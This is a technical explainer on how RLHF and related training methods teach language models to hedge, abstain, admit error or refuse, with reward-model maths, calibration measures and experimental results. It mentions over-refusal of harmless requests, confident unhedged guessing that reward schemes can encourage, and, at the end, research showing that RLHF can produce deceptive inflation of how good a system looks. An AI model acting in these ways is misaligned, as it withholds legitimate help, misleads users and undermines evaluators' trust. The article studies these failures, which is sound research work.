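# Teaching language models when to express uncertainty, admit error or refuse, using reinforcement learning from human feedback

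## The behaviours, and how training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes: people evaluate the model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate those evaluations, and an optimiser changes the first model so that its outputs score well. Developers use RLHF to make chat assistants follow instructions, and also to teach them to say that they are unsure, that they were wrong or that they will not help. The second use is harder because each of those replies is right in some cases and wrong in others that look much the same.

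Suppose someone asks three models in what year the Suez Canal opened, and puts the question to each of them a hundred times. The first model replies 1869, the correct year, almost every time. It should simply say so. The second gives 1869 in sixty replies and 1859, the year digging began, in most of the rest. Its best reply is something like "I think 1869, though that may be off by a decade". The third produces dates scattered across a century and should say that it does not know. Each reply suits the model that gives it and would be a poor reply from either of the others. (Agreement among repeated answers is only a stand-in for knowledge, since a model can also give the same wrong date a hundred times.)

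The second model *hedges*: it gives an answer and marks it as uncertain. The third *abstains*: it gives no answer because it does not know one. *Admitting error* comes later in a conversation. A model that has given the wrong date, 1859, should withdraw it when the user objects, but one that has given the right date, 1869, should keep it. *Challenging a false premise* means pointing out a mistake in the question. If a user asks why Britain built the Suez Canal, a good reply starts by saying that a French-led company built it over British opposition. *Refusing* means declining a request, wholly or in part, because a policy forbids or limits it. A request for a plan to block the canal by sinking a ship might call for a refusal, but a model that declines to explain how the container ship Ever Given blocked it in 2021 *over-refuses*. All of these are boundary behaviours, and most of them exist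 to prevent *hallucination*, a false statement presented as fact.

Models can be too cautious or not cautious enough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each from InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for RLHF on chat assistants. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspected that the first failure arose partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility", and the second because few training prompts contained false premises. They chose the prompts to show these failures, so the examples don't show how common either one was.

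### Two boundaries

Whether a model should answer plainly, hedge or abstain depends on what that model knows, which a labeller (a person whose job is to judge answers) cannot see. A labeller can look up when the canal opened, and can see that "I don't know" contains no date, but cannot tell whether this particular model would have got the date right. Ouyang and colleagues had the same difficulty measuring honesty, which would require comparing a model's output with its belief. They wrote that "we can't infer its beliefs" and measured the truth of its statements instead. A newer model also knows different things, so "I don't know" may be the best reply from one model but not from its successor.

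A written policy that labellers can read sets the boundary for refusals. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, models should obey users and developers except in categories "that require refusal or safe completion". A safe completion is a reply that helps as far as the policy allows. Labellers can still disagree about a hard case, but they can use the text to argue their positions. Policies also change. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

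A policy can also include instructions to hedge. The 2025 *Model Spec* lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. From this, a labeller can learn that hedges are sometimes good, but not which answers from a particular model need one.

The research literature often does not separate the two boundaries. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), uses "abstention" for everything from a hedge to a safety refusal, although its framework distinguishes three grounds for it: the query (which may be ambiguous or beyond what anyone could know), the model's knowledge, and human values. For training, it is more useful to say that a model "abstains" when it does not know the answer and "refuses" when a policy forbids answering, because the information a trainer needs comes from a different source in each case.

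### Demonstrations, preference pairs and the reward model

Training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The first step is *supervised fine-tuning*. Labellers write good replies to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of each reply. Ouyang and colleagues used about 40 contractors and roughly 13,000 prompts for this.

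The next step is to collect *preference pairs*. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller judges which is better. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so the labels were noisy even without the added question of when a hedge is appropriate.

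A *reward model* turns these pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. To fit it, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, which assumes that each answer has some underlying strength and that the stronger one wins more often. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one is

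$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}}}{e^{r_{\text{chosen}}} + e^{r_{\text{rejected}}}} = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}),$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which comes to the same thing as minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

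If both answers score the same, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes its score back above the other answer's. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 2 for "I don't know" is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same question, which is one cause of the problems with using pairwise labels for boundary behaviours.

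### Policy optimisation

The last step changes the language model, which the reinforcement-learning literature calls the *policy* (no relation to the written kind). The model generates answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

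where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from before this step. The second term is the *KL penalty*. It averages, over the answers that the new model gives, the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become than it was for the frozen copy. The weight β sets how much this drift costs. The penalty is there because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and an optimiser with a free hand will find answers that score well and that no person would like.

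The penalty makes it harder to increase boundary behaviours that fine-tuning left rare. Suppose the frozen copy replies "I don't know" to some question 1% of the time, and the right rate is 50%. Once the model being trained reaches that rate, each such reply incurs a penalty of β times log 50, or about 3.9β.

InstructGPT was trained with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). For each token in a sampled answer, PPO estimates an *advantage*, A, which measures how much better the answer did than expected. The expectation comes from a value model, a separate network that predicts the eventual reward at every token. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. To keep one batch of answers from changing the model too much, PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when it was sampled. It then maximises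 the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, where "clip" keeps the ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage by more than a fifth does not increase this quantity any further.

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, does without the value model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

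$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If two of the group's eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each good answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each bad one about −0.58. The rest of the method follows PPO, with the same clipping. As Lambert explains it, the model becomes more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. Dividing by the standard deviation also has side effects, which matter once rewards take more than two values.

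A third method skips the reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model straight on the preference pairs, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

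This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the change in the model's own log-probability in place of the score. DPO takes much less compute to run, and Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, credits it with about 80% or more of the final performance. But it learns from the same pairs, so it misses whatever those pairs leave out.

### Replacing the judge with a checker

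Much recent work uses no human judge. Where a program can check an answer, by comparing a final number with the answer key or running code against tests, the result can serve directly as the reward. This is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). According to Lambert, the name came from the Tülu 3 project in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 model made the method popular in 2025, and developers have since moved a growing share of their training compute to it. Many of them reduce or remove the KL penalty, because an exact check leaves the optimiser less to exploit than a learned score does.

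The typical reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong guess, and in the group of eight above it would get the same −0.58. A model would do better to guess than to abstain, because a guess might be right.

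A checker is nevertheless better than a labeller at finding the limits of a model's knowledge. It can grade a hundred of the model's replies to the Suez question with little effort, and so measure how often the model gets it right, which the labeller could not see. Refusals are harder to check because there is no answer key for whether a request falls under a policy, so a person or another model has to read the request and the policy and judge.

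### Calibration

A model that hedges well is *calibrated*: its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of the answers that it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Here is an invented case with 100 answers:

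| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.00 |
| 30% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.20 |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.09, where zero is perfect. This model got 68 answers right in all, so it could have scored zero by stating 68% confidence every time, but its confidence would then have been useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers therefore often also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

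Calibration error is calculated from numerical confidence, but users mostly see confidence expressed in words. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compares the two in a system built on a Qwen model. The numerical confidence had a calibration error of only about 0.01 to 0.05. Accuracy also fell as the wording became less confident, from 79.9% for claims the system called certain to 41.7% for those it called likely and 28.3% for those it was "not sure" of. But 67% of its answers contained no hedge word, and those were right 58.7% of the time.

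Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how models behave when they aren't asked to state their confidence. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form with the key reference missing ("Of which tribe was this chief?"). On the complete questions, *coverage*, the share of questions the models answered rather than abstained on, was 98.3%, but 39.1% of the answers were wrong. Across both forms, 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedges were more common on wrong answers than on right ones (24.7% against 11.1%), but the difference was too small to reliably tell the two apart (AUROC 0.56). The models had a standing instruction to answer "accurately and concisely", and the request for concision may have reduced hedging.

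## Why demonstrations show the behaviour but not when to use it

A labeller can teach a model to say "I don't know" by writing that reply into some of the demonstrations. In an April 2023 talk at the University of California, Berkeley, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that demonstrations cannot teach the model when to say it, but reinforcement learning can. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his reasoning.

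Schulman pictured the facts a model learns in pretraining as a graph stored in the network, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off it. Suppose a demonstration asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and answers "sci-fi". A model that already knows this learns to output what it knows. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the pretraining text never gave that title, the model learns to answer without knowing the answer, even though the demonstrated answer is correct. Conversely, demonstrating "I don't know" on a question the model could have answered teaches it to withhold what it knows.

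Labellers cannot avoid both mistakes because they don't know which facts the model has learned. A model that writes demonstrations for another model has the same problem. Schulman predicted that small models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers (the recipe behind Alpaca) would learn to follow instructions but also hallucinate more, because they have learned fewer facts than ChatGPT.

Schulman therefore proposed that demonstrations include replies that express uncertainty, challenge a premise or admit an error, so that the model learns what such replies look like. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to give them. This can work only if the model has an internal signal that differs between questions it can answer and questions it can't. Schulman thought models have such a signal, at least for simple questions.

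### Goldberg's version

The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg restated the argument the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), but applied it only to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. Demonstrations work well enough for summarising a supplied text or making up a story, because neither task requires stored facts.

Goldberg also pointed out that fine-tuning a model on an answer outside its knowledge can have two effects. The model can memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but not much use, or it can pick up a general habit of answering without knowledge. Developers want fine-tuning to generalise, but here generalisation causes the harm. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Invented ones are usually wrong and score badly, and the scorer doesn't need information about the model's knowledge.

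Reinforcement learning can only reward replies that the model produces, and a model fresh from ordinary fine-tuning may never say "I don't know". If it says so 1% of the time, a group of eight sampled answers will contain no abstention about 92% of the time. If it says so 0.01% of the time, the figure is 99.9%. In those groups, GRPO has no abstention to compare the guesses with. Goldberg suggested starting with supervised training on "I don't know" and then switching to reinforcement learning, though he worried that either stage might teach the model to say it too often.

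### Can a model tell what it knows?

As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger models gave reasonably well-calibrated probabilities to multiple-choice options when the options were in the right format. They also fine-tuned models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its uncertainty in words, and it remained moderately well calibrated on new kinds of question.

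Later work on how models function internally complicates this. Lindsey and colleagues found that models appear to use separate mechanisms to detect whether an entity is familiar and to retrieve facts about it. A model might therefore recognise Han Solo but be unable to retrieve the title of the film. A model may also have a signal of whether it knows something without using it in its answers. In the five models that Sadi and colleagues tested, hedging barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

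Knowledge also comes in degrees. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured it by repeated sampling. They put each factual question to Google's PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took one "greedy" answer, made by choosing the most probable token at every step, and 16 random samples. That makes 170 answers per question, and more than 15 million in all. They sorted the questions as follows:

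| Category | Greedy answers | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

The "unknown" label was mostly accurate, since the model never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, whatever the researchers then trained it on. The two middle categories, which make up 40% of the questions, fit poorly with an argument that assumes a model either knows a fact or doesn't. On questions in these categories, the model should give an answer and say that it is unsure.

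A model may have stored a fact even if it consistently fails to answer questions about it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that Calderon and colleagues traced most failures to recall rather than storage. They counted a fact as known only if a model got it right across differently phrased questions. So the boundary between answering and abstaining depends on what a model can retrieve, which further training may change.

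### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman and colleagues built their categories to test the claim that correct but unfamiliar answers cause hallucination. They fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and accuracy had fallen. A simple formula accounted for most of the variation:

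$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where each N counts the training examples of that kind that the model had learned to answer, and |D| is the size of the training set. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should cost about 4.2 points. The measured drop between the best stopping point and the end of training was the same size, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

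The damage reached facts the model had been sure of. After 50 passes through a training set of only unknown facts, the model got 55.8% of highly known test questions right, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point. The damage also spread to unrelated kinds of question, so learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Training on "maybe known" facts gave higher overall accuracy than training only on highly known ones (43.6% against 40.5%), mostly because the model got better at "maybe known" questions.

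These results come from one model answering short factual questions, and the worst of them came after more training than developers would normally choose. *Stick to What You Know* lists later studies that found the same effect when looking at long answers and at individual claims in instruction data. Developers have noticed the effect too. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta kept the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

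The cause is less clear. Gekhman and colleagues favoured Schulman's explanation, that the model learns a habit of answering without grounds. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) tests this against other explanations and finds that a main cause is interference between similar facts. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented place with a city-like name, is in Greece, it began to misplace real cities such as Milan. This did not happen when the invented places had codes for names, such as "Loc_fcfb42", even when the model learned many new facts. If the model were just learning to make things up, the code names should have done as much harm. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also reports that training on new facts makes the answers to them more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

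Interference explains how a model loses facts it had, which is mostly what Gekhman and colleagues measured. Schulman's claim is about questions that the model could never answer, and whether it guesses or abstains on them. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested that more directly. They reasoned that a model which can't work out the answers to its unfamiliar training examples can still lower its loss by learning what kind of reply those examples tend to have. The best such "blind guess" is

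$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where s_i is the target reply (or, in reinforcement learning, the reward function) for example i. P does not depend on the question. To check this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In another, the unfamiliar questions had only B or C as their answers. On familiar test questions both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards an even spread over the four letters and the second towards half B and half C. Models do seem to learn a default for questions they can't answer, as Schulman supposed, and they take it from the unfamiliar part of the training data.

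### The InstructGPT numbers

One reader of Goldberg's essay objected that OpenAI's results were evidence against its argument. *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of InstructGPT, gives hallucination rates of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 17.2% for InstructGPT, with all model sizes combined. So the models trained with reinforcement learning hallucinated more than twice as often as those trained only on demonstrations.

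Another commenter replied that the supervised model was ahead only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, and only by a little. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, in which its average lead is 9.4 points. If the three sizes counted equally and the model led at only one, its lead there would have to be at least 28 points.

A better answer is that the labellers counted "hallucination" as adding information that was not in the input, on tasks such as summarising a supplied text. Goldberg had excluded such tasks because doing them well doesn't depend on knowledge stored in the model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of PPO, because Ouyang and colleagues trained the supervised baseline for 16 passes through the demonstrations but started PPO from models trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

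Their results on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common falsehoods, are closer to the point, because the model has to answer from what it knows. The table gives the share of answers that were both true and informative, with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt:

| Training | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 26.7% | 25.3% | 27.1% |
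| PPO | 52.4% | 57.4% | 75.2% |
| PPO with pretraining text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 28.5% | 46.4% | 68.9% |

Reinforcement learning helped at every size, though hardly at all for the smallest InstructGPT. This doesn't show that it taught the models when to abstain. More useful evidence comes from the runs in which the prompt also told models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. In those runs, the largest demonstrations-only model gave true but uninformative answers to about 65% of the questions and true and informative answers to 21%. The largest PPO model did so for 36% and 59%. The demonstrations-only result looks like what Schulman predicted, a model that can abstain but does so far too widely. But the largest InstructGPT did poorly on the same prompt, giving false answers to 39% of the questions. The evidence from this project is mixed, and it does not refute the argument.

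### Sampling the model first

A more serious objection is that labellers can find out what the model knows by asking it. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) ran a pretrained model through the training questions before fine-tuning it. They added "I am sure" to the demonstration when the model's answer matched the answer key, and "I am unsure" when it didn't. Then they fine-tuned the model in the usual way, without reinforcement learning. In the standard version, the "unsure" examples still include the correct answer, so the model is still trained on facts it lacks, but with "I am unsure" added to them.

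They also tried a version that needs no answer key. It asks each question ten times and measures how scattered the answers are by their entropy,

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

where p_j is the share of the ten replies that gave answer j. If all ten agree, u is 0. If six say that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and four say 1859, u is 0.67, and ten different dates give 2.3. The half of the questions with the highest scores get "I am unsure". That cut-off is arbitrary, since a strong model may know far more than half the answers, and a consistent mistake scores 0.

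The researchers judged the main version by how well a model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons across three models, and in four of six on subject areas absent from training. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning to models that consult documents before answering, and cites the method's broad adoption as the reason.

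Kang and colleagues in effect ran a control for this approach by fine-tuning two models on trivia questions with the same number of "I don't know" targets. One model had these targets on unfamiliar questions, and the other had them placed without regard to familiarity. The first abstained more as questions became less familiar, while the second abstained at much the same rate on everything. Both models learned from the demonstrations to say "I don't know", but only the one whose targets matched its own knowledge learned when to say it.

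Gekhman and colleagues tried the same fix on their half-unknown training set, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". At the early stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The version trained on the real answers had answered every question and got 43.0% right. Per hundred questions, the new model gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. Longer training had lowered the original version's accuracy, but it did not lower the new model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Supervised learning had taught the model a useful sense of when to say "I don't know", though the seven lost answers show that it was imperfect.

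### What reinforcement learning still adds

Schulman's argument holds for demonstrations that people write without checking what the model knows. But supervised learning can still teach a model when to use the behaviour, as R-Tuning and related methods do. Like reinforcement learning, these methods use feedback on the model's own answers. Goldberg counted any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, and the sampling step in R-Tuning comes close to meeting that loose definition.

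Reinforcement learning still has an advantage in timing. R-Tuning tests what the model can answer once, before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning then changes what it can answer. Gekhman and colleagues saw accuracy on "maybe known" questions range from 36.6% to 69.9% depending on the training data and how long training lasted. A label from before training can therefore be wrong by the end of it. Reinforcement learning scores new answers from the current model, so its feedback reflects what the model can answer now. Supervised methods could do the same by sampling and relabelling repeatedly, but this would take more computing.

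Long answers are harder to label and score. Checking a model's answer against "1869" is easy, but a biography may contain forty claims, only some of which the model knows. Schulman gave the example of a single error in a hundred lines of code. Marking the whole reply "unsure" would be nearly useless to a reader, and scoring it requires someone or something to find the error.

The argument also hardly applies to refusals, since labellers can read the policy that governs them. Demonstrations can still teach the model to refuse too broadly or too narrowly, but better labels could in principle fix that without anyone sampling the model.

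Reinforcement learning does not by itself put the boundary between answering and abstaining in the right place either. Kang and colleagues trained models with PPO on trivia questions under two sets of rewards. Both gave 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also earned −3, the models guessed at unfamiliar questions, and when it earned 0, they answered "I don't know". Abstaining has to earn more than a likely mistake and less than a likely right answer. Schulman acknowledged that OpenAI's reward model at the time could not do this reliably, because it learned which of two answers people preferred but not by how much.

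## What a choice between two answers can and cannot teach

Schulman's complaint about reward models trained on rankings matters only for some tasks. Picking the better of two summaries requires knowing which one people prefer, but not by how much. When a model decides whether to abstain, it is choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble, because its answer could turn out to be right or wrong. The value of that gamble depends on how good a right answer would be and how bad a wrong one would be.

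### The answer threshold

Let a right answer earn a reward of c, an abstention a, and a wrong answer w, with c > a > w. A model whose answer has probability p of being right earns pc + (1 − p)w on average by answering, and a by abstaining. Answering pays when

$$p > \frac{a - w}{c - w}.$$

The right-hand side is the *answer threshold*. Adding the same number to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change it. It depends only on how the difference in reward between abstaining and being wrong compares with the difference between being right and abstaining.

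Take the model from the Suez example that gives the correct year in 60% of its replies, and suppose it must either answer plainly or abstain:

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answer threshold | Best choice at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | Answer |
| 1 | 0 | −4 | 0.8 | Abstain |

All three rows rank the outcomes in the same order, so a careful judge who thinks mistakes are trivial will label every preference pair the same way as one who thinks they are disastrous. Nobody can tell from the labels which judge wrote them, even though the first wants this model to answer and the second wants it to abstain.

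The formula also explains why the reward for abstaining mattered so much in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. With rewards of 2 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a mistake, the threshold was 0.6. When abstaining also earned −3, the threshold was 0, so the model did best by always guessing. Goldberg suggested very high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative ones for mistakes, and warned that this is "not easy to get right". One difficulty is that the threshold depends on the exact scores. Scores of 10, 1 and −10 fit the description and give a threshold of 0.55, but shrinking the penalty for a mistake to −2 lowers it to 0.25.

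Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of the point. They imagine two possible models, one better on the first of two prompts and the other better on the second. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any algorithm that uses only the comparisons must pick the same model for both developers, and one of them gets the wrong model. The same problem arises with abstention when a model can't tell two obscure questions apart and would get one right and the other wrong. It can answer both or abstain on both, and which is better depends on how much the right answer matters relative to the wrong one.

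### How Bradley–Terry fitting sets the gaps

Policy optimisation maximises average reward, so its result depends on the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores. The Bradley–Terry loss produces those gaps from labels that record only which answer was preferred.

When raters are unanimous, their labels don't limit the gap between the two answers' scores. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the preferred answer leads by 1, 0.0067 if it leads by 5 and 0.000045 if it leads by 10. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite, and the actual gap depends on when training stops and on any *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) similarly prove in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that, for two related losses, once a reward model fits every training label, multiplying all its scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers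 the loss further.

Multiplying every score by the same number wouldn't move the threshold, but changing the ratio of the two gaps would. Unanimous labels don't determine that ratio, so it has to depend on something other than how harmful a mistake is. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of each kind of pair, and training adds a penalty on the squares of the scores. The two gaps are then equal by symmetry, which puts the threshold at 0.5 whether a mistake is trivial or fatal. If the data compare abstentions with wrong answers more often than with right ones, the threshold rises, so the model's caution depends on the make-up of the dataset.

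Disagreement among raters makes the gaps finite. Under Bradley–Terry, if a share s of raters prefers one answer to another, the gap between their scores is ln(s/(1 − s)). Suppose 90% prefer a right answer to an abstention, and 60% prefer an abstention to a wrong answer. The gaps are then ln 9 = 2.197 and ln 1.5 = 0.405, and the threshold is

$$\frac{0.405}{2.197 + 0.405} \approx 0.16.$$

A model trained on these scores should guess even when five guesses in six would be wrong. The raters disagreed about whether a wrong answer is worse than none, and the formula turns that disagreement into a small penalty for mistakes, even though the raters never endorsed guessing at such odds. Any general dislike of hedged or empty replies would further lower the confidence at which the model should guess.

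Getting a high threshold this way requires nearly perfect agreement. If 90% of raters still prefer right answers to abstentions, a threshold of 0.8 requires the reward gap between abstentions and wrong answers to be four times the gap between right answers and abstentions. Raters would then have to prefer abstentions to wrong answers by odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, so only about one in 6,600 could prefer the wrong answer. Casper and colleagues list agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three RLHF projects. Those are averages over all kinds of pairs, and people surely agree more about plain factual mistakes, but even one label in a thousand favoring the wrong answer would put the threshold below 0.8.

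Whitfill and Slocum give an example of the same problem. In one pair of answers, the worse one differs only by an obvious spelling mistake. In another, it contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements about the same value. That value reflects how reliably people notice a difference and agree on it, which can be easy even when the difference hardly matters.

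A further problem arises when the reward model can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones and has to give every confident date on some kind of question the same score. Suppose the raters do know which dates are right, and always prefer a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to a wrong answer. A confident date then beats "I don't know" exactly as often as it is right, so the reward model scores it higher whenever such dates are right more than half the time. The threshold is again 0.5, however much harm a mistake does. Casper and colleagues note that, more generally, comparisons favour options with a high median value rather than a high average.

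Teaching a model when to refuse also requires knowing how much worse one answer is than another. A label can show that raters prefer a helpful reply to a needless refusal, and a refusal to a harmful reply, but not how many needless refusals they would accept to prevent one harmful reply.

### Errors that raters miss

According to The Decoder, Schulman also said that labellers may lack the information to verify a statement. Suppose a labeller catches a share q of the wrong answers and scores the rest as if they were right. If a right answer earns c and a wrong answer that is caught earns w, wrong answers earn an average of qw + (1 − q)c. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a caught error, a labeller who catches half the errors gives wrong answers an average of 0, the same as abstaining. Guessing then scores at least as well as abstaining on average, so the best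 policy is to answer every question.

More generally, if t is the threshold the developer wants, the threshold that the model actually faces is

$$t' = 1 - \frac{1 - t}{q},$$

or zero if this is negative.

| Intended threshold | Rater catches 90% of errors | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Assuming that raters catch half of a model's errors isn't especially pessimistic. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. They also cite a finding that people overlook security holes introduced by coding assistants. Raters will do better on questions whose answers they can look up, such as the year the Suez Canal opened. Training therefore encourages guessing most on subjects where guesses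 are hardest to check.

The bottom row of the table shows that a heavy penalty can make up for errors the rater misses, provided the rater can give a score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −4. Even if the rater catches only 40% of mistakes, wrong answers average −1, so abstaining still beats a guess that is sure to be wrong. In a pairwise comparison, the same rater prefers the wrong answer to the abstention 60% of the time, because the label doesn't record the size of the penalty. Casper and colleagues give an example in which comparisons instead undervalue a good option. One option is always worth 1, and another is worth 10, but evaluators notice the second option's value only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. The evaluators' own judgements of the second option average 4, yet it loses most of its comparisons.

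Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the general case, in which an evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did and has to form a belief about the rest. They show that RLHF then maximises how good the system's behaviour looks to the evaluator. Where the resulting policy and a truly optimal one come apart, they prove that the RLHF policy must show at least one of two faults:

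- *deceptive inflation*, where the evaluator overestimates the system's performance by more than they would under the truly optimal policy, and the system looks better as a result;
- *overjustification*, where the system does its real job worse in order to stop the evaluator from underestimating it.

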